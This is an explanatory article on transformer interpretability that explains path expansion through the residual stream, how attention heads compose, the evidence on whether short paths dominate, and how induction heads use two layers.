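# Transformer circuits that need several layers, and the claim that short paths dominate

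## What are the paths through a transformer, and how does one head build on another?

Most current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to a running total. Information can therefore travel from the input text to the prediction by many routes, some through every layer and some past nearly all of them. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied image-recognition networks with the same additive design. From experiments on deleted layers and on gradients, they concluded that only the relatively short routes matter for training. Language models nevertheless contain mechanisms, called circuits, in which one component depends on what another computed in an earlier layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage,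 Nanda and colleagues (2021) described a well-known example, the induction head, which developed only in models with at least two attention layers. Whether such circuits conflict with the claim about short routes depends on how one defines a route and counts its length.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 768 numbers in a small model. Each layer in turn updates these vectors, and after the last layer the model predicts the next token. One run through all these steps is a forward pass.

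The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Every layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it back, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus all the updates so far. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

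A transformer has attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original size. An attention layer followed by an MLP layer makes up one transformer block. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, has 96 blocks.

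After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Since the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as the sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP layer. Every component has its own term, but a late component's term still includes the effects of what earlier components contributed to its input. Path expansion is a way to separate out those effects.

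### Inside an attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and their outputs add together. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, and these weights sum to 1. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. The head then takes a vector from each position, computes the weighted average of these vectors, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Researchers say that a head "attends to" a token, "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, and each verb is shorthand for a matrix multiplication.

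An attention head uses four learned matrices. The query matrix produces a vector from the current position, and the key matrix produces one from each position the head can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The value matrix produces another vector from each of these positions. The head sums these vectors using the attention weights, and the output matrix maps the sum back to the size of the residual stream.

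Elhage and colleagues observed that these matrices act only in pairs. The query and key matrices multiply into a single matrix, the QK circuit, which sets where the head attends. The value and output matrices multiply into another, the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes when it attends to a given position.

A one-layer attention-only model can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". If a single head does both, it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at", because no part of the head handles all three words together. The QK circuit matches "keep" with "in" or "at", and the separate OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay".

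Let X be a table whose rows are the vectors at each token position, P the head's attention pattern, and W its OV matrix. The head's output is then P X W. Multiplying by P on the left mixes rows, which moves information between positions, while multiplying by W on the right transforms each row in the same way. As Taylor (2024) points out in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, attention patterns are the only part of the network that can move data between tokens.

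The product is not linear in X, because P also depends on X through the queries, the keys and the softmax. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern. The second run uses the recorded patterns in place of the computed ones, so P is constant and each head is a linear function of its input. They call this freezing the attention patterns, and the expansion of a transformer into separate paths depends on it.

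### Counting the routes

The counting is easiest to follow in a general residual network, where each block computes some function of the stream and adds it back. With input y₀ and two blocks f₁ and f₂, the stream after the first block is y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀), and after the second it is y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁). Substituting the first equation into the second gives

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

The term y₀ skips both blocks. The term f₁(y₀) goes through block 1 and skips block 2. The last term goes through block 2, but its input reaches that block both directly and through block 1. This gives four paths: through neither block, through block 1 only, through block 2 only, and through both.

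A third block would double the number of routes, since each of the four could enter the new block or skip it. A network of n blocks therefore has 2ⁿ routes, and Veit and colleagues label each one with a string of n binary digits, 1 for a block the route enters and 0 for a block it skips. The number of routes through exactly k blocks is the binomial coefficient "n choose k". One route passes through all n blocks and n routes pass through just one, while the great majority pass through about n/2. In a network of 54 blocks, more than 95% of the routes pass through 19 to 35 blocks.

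These counts depend on the unit. A transformer block makes two additions to the stream, one from attention and one from the MLP layer, and so offers four routes by itself. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) writes them out for a block that has been replaced by a linear approximation:

(I + M)(I + A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv

Here v is the incoming vector, I leaves it unchanged, and A and M are the linear versions of the attention and MLP layers. The four terms correspond to the paths that bypass both layers, use only attention, use only the MLP, and use both in turn. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) likewise counts a model of L blocks as 2L sub-layers. GPT-3 has 2⁹⁶ paths (about 8 × 10²⁸) if each block counts as one unit, and 2¹⁹² (about 6 × 10⁵⁷) if each sub-layer does. Counting each attention head separately gives even more.

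Counting the routes also does not give a sum with one term for each route. The last term of the two-block expansion, f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)), equals f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)) if f₂ is linear, but generally not otherwise. For example, (1 + 2)² is 9, whereas 1² + 2² is 5, and the missing 4 comes from the two inputs acting together. Real blocks are nonlinear because they contain softmaxes, normalization and the nonlinear functions of the MLP layers. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the forward computation of such a network unrolls directly into the input plus one term per block, a sum that grows only linearly with depth.

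Getting from there to 2ⁿ separate terms requires a further assumption or an approximation. If every block is linear, the split is exact. For ordinary blocks, Chen and colleagues use truncated Taylor series, which approximate a function near a chosen point by a polynomial, and obtain 2ⁿ path terms plus a remainder. The remainder need not vanish as they use higher-degree polynomials, so they present the result as a way to rewrite the network and don't promise that the path terms alone approximate it well. The gradient, which measures how a tiny change in the input would change the output, does split exactly into 2ⁿ parts, because every smooth block acts as a linear one for tiny changes.

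All of this assumes that skipping a block leaves the signal unchanged, which is not true in some recent models. The language models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) have several parallel residual streams, and an input-dependent matrix mixes them at every layer, including on the path that skips the layer. In Kimi K3, according to its developer, Kimi (2026), layers draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers instead of using a uniform running sum. These models still have paths, but each skip now has its own weights. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) cautions that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to models with several.

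### Two attention layers with their patterns fixed

For a transformer without MLP layers, freezing the attention patterns supplies the linearity that the expansion needs. Take the smallest interesting case, two layers with one head each. Write P₁ and P₂ for the frozen patterns, W₁ and W₂ for the OV matrices, and U for the unembedding matrix. After the first layer the stream is X + P₁XW₁. The second head applies its own pattern and OV matrix to that whole sum and adds the result, and since everything is now linear, the brackets multiply out:

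logits = XU + P₁XW₁U + P₂XW₂U + P₂P₁XW₁W₂U

This is the path expansion of the model, and each term is one complete path from tokens to logits.

| Term | Heads on the path | What the path does |
|---|---|---|
| XU | none | The direct path: links each token to the one likely to follow it |
| P₁XW₁U | first-layer head | Moves information between positions once |
| P₂XW₂U | second-layer head | Moves information between positions once |
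| P₂P₁XW₁W₂U | both heads | Moves information twice, the second head carrying on what the first one delivered |

The direct path never moves information between positions, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow the current one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama".

The two-head term has the same form as a single-head term, with P₂P₁ in place of the attention pattern and W₁W₂ in place of the OV matrix. It is therefore called a virtual attention head. The pair acts as one head, although the model's parameters include no such head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the product of their patterns points two tokens back, which neither head does alone.

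In a two-layer model with H heads per layer, the expansion has one direct path, 2H single-head terms and H² two-head terms, which are the virtual heads. With twelve heads per layer, the usual number in the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, there are 169 terms, of which 144 are virtual heads. The number of ordinary heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the number of layers and the number of three-head combinations with the cube.

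The formula relies on two simplifications. The first concerns layer normalization, which rescales the stream each time a layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this step into the neighbouring matrices, but the scale factor varies with the input, so it has to be frozen along with the attention patterns. The scaling also makes it hard to compare the sizes of paths through different layers. The second simplification is that the formula leaves out MLP layers, which remain nonlinear even when attention is frozen. In a full transformer, the expansion can run up to an MLP layer's input and start again from its output, but it cannot pass through the layer without an approximation.

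### Q-, K- and V-composition

A second-layer head computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that already contains the first layer's output. It can therefore build on an earlier head in three ways. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition, depending on whether the query, key or value matrix reads what the earlier head wrote. This invented sentence, with each word treated as one token, illustrates the difference: "Anna shut the steel drawer and the oak drawer, then varnished it."

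In K-composition, an earlier head changes the key that a later head computes for a position. The two "drawer" tokens start with the same embedding. If a first-layer head copies the preceding word into each position, one "drawer" position also holds information about "steel" and the other about "oak". A second-layer head whose key matrix reads this information can attend to the oak drawer rather than the steel one. Induction heads rely on K-composition.

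In Q-composition, the earlier head changes the later head's query. The embedding of "it" doesn't indicate which noun is relevant. Once a first-layer head has copied "varnished" to that position, the second-layer head's query can include it, and nouns for wooden things can receive higher attention scores than nouns for metal things.

In V-composition, the earlier head changes the information that the later head moves. Suppose an earlier head has copied "oak" to the second "drawer", and the second-layer head at "it" attends to that "drawer" and reads "oak" through its value matrix. "Oak" then reaches "it" in two steps, even if the second head gives no weight to the position of "oak". In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) likewise distinguishes composition through queries or keys, which changes where attention goes,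 from composition through values, which changes only the information transferred.

A head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have hundreds or tens of thousands, so two heads can easily use separate parts of it and never interact. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines each type of composition by whether the later head's query, key or value matrix reads in a subspace (a set of directions in the stream) that the earlier head has affected. Elhage and colleagues measure this overlap by multiplying the earlier head's OV matrix by the later head's OV matrix for value composition, or by its QK matrix for query and key composition, and dividing the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. The score indicates how strongly two heads are connected and depends only on the weights, not on the text.

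The three types enter the path expansion differently. V-composition is the two-head term, P₂P₁XW₁W₂U. Q- and K-composition appear one level down, in the calculation of P₂. Write E for what the first head added to the stream, so that E = P₁XW₁, and B for the second head's QK matrix. Before softmax, that head's attention scores are

(X + E)B(X + E)ᵀ = XBXᵀ + EBXᵀ + XBEᵀ + EBEᵀ

where the raised T swaps rows and columns. The left-hand factor in each product supplies the queries and the right-hand factor the keys. The first product uses the embeddings alone, the second is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the last combines the two. Softmax then turns their sum into the single table P₂, and nothing in the finished table records which product was responsible for which weight.

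Paths can also be broken down in other ways. Taylor expands the queries, keys and values of the second layer together, which yields ten terms for two layers: three without composition, three with a single composition and four with two or three at once. This expansion is only approximate, because softmax does not act on each term separately. Taylor also calls a K-composed pair of heads "virtual", a word Elhage and colleagues reserve for V-composition. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) splits a head into three nodes, for the queries, the keys and the weighted sum, so that the diagram shows connections into the queries or keys separately.

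With the attention patterns fixed, only V-composition creates a longer term. Q- and K-composition change the numbers in P₂, the second head's attention pattern, but add no terms. P₂XW₂U therefore counts as a path through one head even when the second head could not have produced P₂ without the first.

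## What is the evidence that short paths do most of the work?

The idea that short paths dominate began with image networks and later spread to language models. It now covers three claims that people often conflate. The short-path claim is that the useful paths are much shorter than the network's depth. The independence claim is that paths work separately, like the models in an ensemble, which all answer the same question and have their answers averaged. The single-head claim is that paths through one attention head are enough.

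A chain of two to four heads is short enough to fit the short-path claim, since even GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 12 attention layers and larger models have many more. But it conflicts with the other two claims. If an earlier head in the chain is missing, the last head receives the wrong input, whereas removing one member of an ensemble leaves the others' outputs intact. A chain also needs more than one head by definition.

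### Deleting and shuffling modules in an image network

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network has 54 two-layer modules, each with a skip connection around it. After training, they deleted one module at a time, leaving only the skip connection to carry the signal past that point. For comparison, they deleted layers from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output.

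Deleting any one layer reduced the VGG network's performance to chance. In the residual network, most deletions made no noticeable difference, and deleting one of the few modules that lower the image's resolution did only modest harm. The results differ because VGG has a single path, which any deletion breaks, whereas deleting a module from a residual network removes only the half of the paths that run through it.

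When Veit and colleagues deleted several modules at once, the error rose smoothly with the number of deletions. Deleting 10 modules leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper gives one in a million, apparently by mistake). The error with 10 modules deleted was around 20%, roughly three times the full model's reported 6.10%. After 20 deletions, performance dropped severely. They also swapped randomly chosen pairs of modules, which puts some late processing before early processing and creates paths the network never used in training. The error again rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

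One would expect a gradual decline from an ensemble, and Veit and colleagues conclude that the paths do not strongly depend on each other. The experiments support this for the typical module and image, but they are less informative about exceptions, because a pair of modules that work in series on a small share of images would hardly affect the overall error.

Deleting modules also provides evidence about path length, because a long path is more likely than a short one to run through a deleted module. If d of n modules are deleted, the share of paths through x modules that survive is C(n − d, x) / C(n, x). With 10 of 54 modules deleted, 34% of paths through 5 modules survive, compared with 8% through 11, 1.5% through 17 and 0.04% through 27. The network still classifies about four in five images correctly, which is consistent with reliance on short paths. But most of the short paths are gone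 too, so the surviving paths must carry much the same information as the deleted ones.

### Where the gradient comes from

Veit and colleagues measured the role of path length more directly with the gradient, the signal used to adjust each module during training. They ran images forward through the whole network. On the way back, they passed the gradient through k randomly chosen modules and sent it along the skip connection everywhere else. They found that the gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially with k, based on 1,000 measurements for each value of k.

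The number of paths rises steeply with length up to 27 modules. The total gradient from paths of a given length is the number of such paths times the typical gradient along one of them. If each module cut the gradient to a quarter, for example, the total for length k would be proportional to "54 choose k" times (1/4)ᵏ, which peaks at around 11 modules and has nearly all its weight between 5 and 17. In the measurements, almost all the gradient likewise came from paths through 5 to 17 modules (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

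To check whether the long paths were needed, they trained a new network from scratch, using only 23 randomly chosen modules for each batch of images. The paths then averaged 11.5 modules in length, and none could exceed 23. This network had an error of 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The retraining result is the best evidence in the study for the short-path claim because it concerns performance, not just gradient size. The gradient measurement has two weaknesses. First, it multiplies a typical gradient size by the number of paths, which ignores that gradients can reinforce or cancel each other depending on their directions. Second, the forward pass ran through every module, so the gradient along a short path depended on activations that longer paths had helped produce. Freezing a transformer's attention patterns similarly hides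 the earlier computation that produced them.

The "short" paths here pass through 5 to 17 modules, which is longer than a chain of four heads, so the result doesn't rule out such chains. Later work has questioned whether separate paths are the right unit of analysis. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) examines whether the corrections from different modules, and the interactions among them, form sparse units that depend on the input, rather than treating paths as outputs to add up.

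### Paths through attention heads

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, applied the idea to transformers and measured a path's length by the number of heads it passes through. A model with L layers and H heads per layer has (L choose l) × Hˡ paths of length l. With six layers and two heads per layer, there are 12 paths of length one and 240 of length four.

Dong and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect little from the long paths. A head computes weighted averages, so its outputs at different positions tend to be more alike than its inputs. The attention scores then vary less between positions, so the next head averages more evenly. They proved that in a network of attention layers alone, without skip connections or MLP layers, this process drives all positions towards the same vector extremely fast if the weights are small enough. They estimate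 that the differences between positions could shrink a thousandfold in two or three layers, compared with about a dozen for ordinary repeated averaging.

Skip connections prevent this collapse, and Dong and colleagues attribute the effect to short paths. But the theorem does not show that every long path is useless. A head that puts almost all its weight on one earlier position, as previous-token heads do, copies a vector instead of averaging many. Two such heads in series can pass information on with little loss.

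Their experiment used three small tasks: memorizing random labels for 500 English sentences, sorting eight letters, and deciding which of ten points lie on the outer boundary of the set. For each task, they trained a six-layer model with two or three heads per layer. They randomly sampled paths of a given length, added the paths' outputs, and measured how well the sum alone solved the task. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, respectively. Longer paths did little better than guessing, and the path that skips every head contained no useful information.

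This experiment is the most direct test of the single-head claim here, but it holds the attention patterns fixed at the values the full network computes, so it cannot detect Q- or K-composition. Dong and colleagues note that the paths are interdependent, because the same head takes part in many of them. Testing each path length separately may also miss long paths that predict badly by themselves but supply a useful correction when added to the short ones. The results show that many single-head terms together account for much of the answer on three small tasks, but not that the heads could have produced those terms without each other.

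### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

The most detailed evidence for a large language model comes from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025). The paper studied Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, counting each transformer block as one layer. Most of the tests used ten problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics word problems.

They first compared the size of each layer's update with the size of the residual stream at that point. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. For much of the first half, updates pointed partly against the stream and so erased some of its content. From around the middle onwards, they mostly pointed along it and strengthened what was already there.

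The drop in the relative size of updates is weak evidence by itself that short paths dominate. The residual stream grows as updates accumulate, so an update of constant size is a shrinking fraction of it. Training also commonly includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages later layers from compensating with larger updates. And a small update can matter a lot if it lies in a direction that a later head's query or key matrix reads.

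In the layer-skipping experiment, Csordás and colleagues directly tested how much later layers depend on earlier ones. They removed one layer, let the change run through the rest of the model, including its attention patterns, and recorded how much each later layer's update changed. They took the largest change over all positions and prompts, because some later layers might matter only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less but changed the final prediction about as much. The layers in the second half therefore matter to the prediction but mostly don't build on one another.

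In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only at positions up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model barely affected these later tokens, except for a few layers near the very top. They also applied the final unembedding to the stream at intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens. The overlap between these early predictions and the model's final top five tokens began to rise sharply at about the model's midpoint. They conclude that the first half gathers information and may build on earlier results, while the second half refines the prediction for the current token.

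For Llama, then, the independence claim fits only the second half of the model. This gives the short-path claim some support, since a signal has little need to pass through many late layers in series. But useful paths could still be about 40 layers long, half the depth of the model, because the first half could contain long chains. The experiment cannot settle the single-head claim, because each layer contains many heads and an MLP.

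Csordás and colleagues also tested for direct connections between pairs of layers. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer and measured how the later layer's update changed, without letting the change spread any further. The map of effects on later tokens had sparse bright spots, each marking a pair of layers in which the later one depended strongly on the earlier one. The two layers were not always close together. They interpret the spots as signs of mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads. The map does not identify the heads involved or the behaviour they support, but it shows strong dependence between particular layers, even in a model whose later layers mostly work independently.

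The split between the two halves also appeared in other Llama models and in smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, however, the early layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens, and a single layer, around layer 40, drew on the output of many previous layers at once. Such a connection can span half the network and still involve only two steps. Csordás and colleagues also looked for deeper processing on questions that take more steps to answer and found none.

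### How loss falls with depth

Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, depth predicted performance even after controlling for width. This could happen even if later layers mostly work independently, because the layers could act as an ensemble. Averaging over more members reduces an ensemble's error even if no member does anything new.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compared this explanation with two others. In compositional assembly, each layer handles a higher level of abstraction than the one before. In procedural assembly, the layers are small steps along a smooth route, and a deeper model takes smaller steps. In ensemble averaging, every layer approximates the same overall change with its own error, and the errors partly cancel.

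Compositional assembly predicts that simple inputs need fewer layers, so their vectors should stop changing early. Liu and colleagues tested this on Pythia-410m, a small open language model, by measuring the angle through which each layer turned the vector at a token position. For about 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all made similar small turns. The other 0.4% changed little in the middle layers, and the ones that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn per middle layer was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so the deeper models spread the change over more layers. The first and last layers made large turns in models of every depth, which suggests that they have distinct functions.

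Liu and colleagues then separated the effect of depth on the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. They fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which an earlier study had trained at many sizes, to the formula

L = a/mᵅ + b/ℓᵝ + c/Dᵞ + L₀

where m is the width of the model, ℓ the number of layers and D the amount of training data. L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. The fitted exponent for depth, β, was 1.2 ± 0.3, close to 1. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. On average the formula matched the measured losses to within 0.4%.

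Ensemble averaging predicts an exponent of 1. If each of ℓ layers contributes an independent error of about 1/ℓ, the sum of the errors has a typical size of √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it scales as 1/ℓ. On a smooth route, a well-trained layer contributes an error of only about 1/ℓ². The same reasoning gives a total error of 1/ℓ^1.5 and a loss that scales as 1/ℓ³, an exponent of 3.

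Liu and colleagues confirmed both predictions with small residual networks trained to imitate a 128-layer one. When all layers of the 128-layer network had the same weights, which makes its computation smooth, the exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training. The exponent stayed near 1 when the layers had independent random weights. In that case, the updates in the imitating networks were similar in size and almost unrelated from one layer to the next, like those in real language models. From this they infer that most layers of language models act as an ensemble.

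Liu and colleagues draw this inference by elimination, and they acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern. The small networks had no attention, and the smooth case also gave an exponent near 1 while training was incomplete. More importantly for composed circuits, layers could form groups that each perform a different function, with averaging inside each group.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle" in Pythia-12b and then restored the original vector at one position and layer at a time. Restoring it helped in a group of earlier layers, which combine the words of the name, and in a group of later layers, which extract the city at "downtown". Adding layers to either group could reduce that group's error by averaging, but the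 later group would still depend on what the earlier one retrieved. Inverse depth scaling is therefore evidence that similar layers act independently, and it is compatible with a short chain between groups.

### Inverse depth scaling from nonlinear attention

Liu and colleagues leave open why the layers become so similar. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention*, suggest the softmax as a cause, since it lets a head concentrate on a few relevant tokens. In their experiments, a small attention model must predict a new vector's label from many labeled input vectors. In the easy version, it has to copy the label of the closest match, which a single softmax layer can do. In the harder version, it has to average the labels of the two closest matches.

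On the harder task, the loss of the softmax models fell towards a floor at a rate close to 1/L, where L is the number of layers, for every data distribution that Peng and colleagues tried. Models with linear attention, which lack the softmax, stopped improving after one or two layers. The ideal attention pattern gives exactly half the weight to each of two tokens and none to the others, and a smooth softmax has difficulty matching it. Each layer's error is slightly different, so averaging several layers reduces the overall error.

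Peng and colleagues express the loss as

loss = C + (A − C)/L

where A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction and C is the average product of the errors of two different layers. If all layers make the same error, A equals C and extra layers bring no benefit. If their errors are unrelated, C is zero and the loss is A/L. The equation is exact but doesn't produce inverse depth scaling by itself, since A and C could also change with depth. Peng and colleagues established by experiment that both C and the difference A − C settle towards constants as depth increases.

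This explains how an ensemble of attention layers could arise, but it is limited evidence for the independence claim. In the main model, every layer reads the same unchanged context and the output is the average of the layers' predictions, so the layers are independent by design. Peng and colleagues also tried running the layers in series with a shared residual stream, and found an approximate inverse-depth trend beyond moderate depth. They caution that full language models need not work this way.

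The task also leaves out the step that would require a chain. In a language model, an earlier head has to attach information to a token before an induction head can find that token as a match and copy the information. In this experiment, each input vector arrives with its label already attached. The results show why several layers might usefully repeat the retrieval step, but they do not test whether retrieval can work without the earlier step.

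### The role of training

Some of the evidence that transformers make little use of their depth depends on how the model was trained. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis et al., 2025) compared a conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model with models of the same final design that started small and gained copies of their middle layers during training. On a task that involves tracking variables' values, the conventional model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Swapping two single layers did little harm to any of the models, except near the input.

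The better of the two growing methods reached the same loss on held-out text as conventional training (1.96), but it scored 18.59% on mathematical word problems, compared with 13.75% for conventional training. Two models can thus have the same average loss but use their depth differently, so a scaling law for the loss gives limited information about circuits. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), however, compares the redundancy between layers with a null baseline and attributes it to the architecture, not to a fault in training. Both findings can be right if residual networks tend to develop similar layers by default and the training method changes how similar those layers become.

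The depth a model uses also varies from token to token. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, decoded the intermediate predictions of four language models with a trained version of the logit lens. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third after the last layer. Later layers changed about 80% of those early predictions. Predictions of function words such as "the" tended to settle in earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs. In factual answers of several tokens, the first token needed more layers than the rest.

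These results are evidence against the idea that a model has nearly finished computing its prediction after a few layers, but they do not show that its useful paths are long. A head in layer 30 can read the original embedding directly and change the prediction, and that path passes through only one head. To show that a late head depends on an earlier one, researchers have to intervene on the connection between them.

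## How does an induction head use two layers?

An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that labels each token with the token before it. Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism from the weights and attention patterns of small attention-only models. Researchers at Redwood Research later intervened on the connections between the heads and found that this account omits much of the information that induction heads use from the first layer.

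### From "Mrs" to "Dursley"

Given the text "Mrs Dursley sighed. Then Mrs", with each word treated as one token, a model with an induction head can predict "Dursley" next, even if the name was rare in its training data. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the mechanism into five steps. The first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies it. The second-layer head then reads the right parts of the residual stream, finds the match and copies the answer.

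A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, which it can do using positional information alone. At "Dursley", the head attends to "Mrs", and its OV circuit adds a transformed copy of the "Mrs" embedding to the residual stream. The stream at "Dursley" then contains information about both "Dursley" and the token before it. Likewise, the stream at "sighed" gains information about "Dursley".

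The induction head is in the second layer and acts at the final "Mrs". Its query comes from the embedding of "Mrs", and its keys come from the labels. The key at "Dursley" carries the label "Mrs", so it matches the query and the head attends to "Dursley". The value matrix reads the identity of "Dursley" itself, and the OV circuit raises that token's logit.

The induction head has to take its keys from the label and its values from the tokens' own embeddings. If its keys came from the embeddings, the query would match the earlier "Mrs", and the head would copy "Mrs". It would also copy "Mrs" if it attended to "Dursley" but took its value from the label. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text. The value vector there is small, so the heads add almost nothing.

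Only the induction head moves "Dursley" to the end of the text, so the prediction counts as a path through one head when the attention patterns are frozen.

### Why the score needs the neighbour

The right continuation of "Mrs Figg met Mr Dursley. Mrs" is "Figg", while the right continuation of "Mr Figg met Mrs Dursley. Mrs" is "Dursley". Each name has the same position in both texts, and both texts end with the same token. If the keys depended only on each token's embedding and position, each name would get the same score in both texts, so the head would favour the same name both times.

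*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the same reason for the second layer: at the start, the token to copy shares no information with the token that has to find it. This limits what a single attention score can do, but does not by itself rule out a one-layer model with many heads or modified keys.

The previous-token head supplies the missing information through the K-composition term in the induction head's attention scores, XBEᵀ. Here B is the induction head's QK matrix, and E = P₁XW₁ is what the earlier head wrote, with attention pattern P₁ and OV matrix W₁. Written out, the term is

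XBEᵀ = X(BW₁ᵀ)XᵀP₁ᵀ

Elhage and colleagues write the same term as

Id ⊗ A(previous) ⊗ W

The tensor product ⊗ here separates the operations on query positions, on key positions and on the tokens themselves. Id is the identity, so the query at the final "Mrs" uses that position's own token. A(previous) is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, and it shifts the key information forward by one place. W compares the two resulting tokens. It is a table built from the embeddings and BW₁ᵀ, with one entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary.

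If the earlier head attends only to the previous token, the term adds this amount to the score between a query at position i and a key at position j:

score(i, j) = W(token i, token j − 1)

For the final "Mrs" and "Dursley", the amount is W("Mrs", "Mrs"). Induction works if W has large entries on its diagonal, which pair each token with itself. The same table then works for any repeated token, including in pairs of words that never occurred together in training.

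Suppose a match scores 8, every other token scores 0, and the text has 100 tokens. Softmax then gives the matching position e⁸/(e⁸ + 99), or about 97% of the attention. If the previous-token head puts half its attention on unrelated tokens, the match's score falls to 4 and its share to about 36%. Without the previous-token head's label, the match also scores 0 and its share is 1%.

A model that stores positions in the residual stream can also build an induction head through Q-composition. An earlier head at the final "Mrs" could attend to the first "Mrs" and copy its position, and a later head could then use that position in its query to attend to the token after the first "Mrs". This also takes two heads in series. Elhage and colleagues' models could not easily use this method, because they add positions only to the queries and keys, not to the residual stream.

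### Signs of the mechanism in the weights

Elhage and colleagues looked for the connection between the two heads in the weights of a two-layer model. The composition score for the keys is

‖BW₁ᵀ‖ / (‖B‖ ‖W₁‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Even unrelated matrices overlap a little, so the researchers subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. With random orientations, the ratio is about 1/√d, where d is the size of the stream, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions. Two 64-dimensional heads that share all their directions, with equal weight on each, would score 1/√64, or 0.125.

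In the published diagram, the only connections that stood out were strong K-composition between a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. Most of the other heads seemed to work alone.

Chris Olah, a co-author, later published a correction to this diagram. To save computation, the software had reordered the matrices in the product, which preserves eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. The resulting score measured how much the induction head's query draws on the subspace that the previous-token head moves data into. An induction head should do this, so the faulty score highlighted induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

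The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction leaves the basic mechanism intact but contradicts the claim that one first-layer head accounts for all the significant composition.

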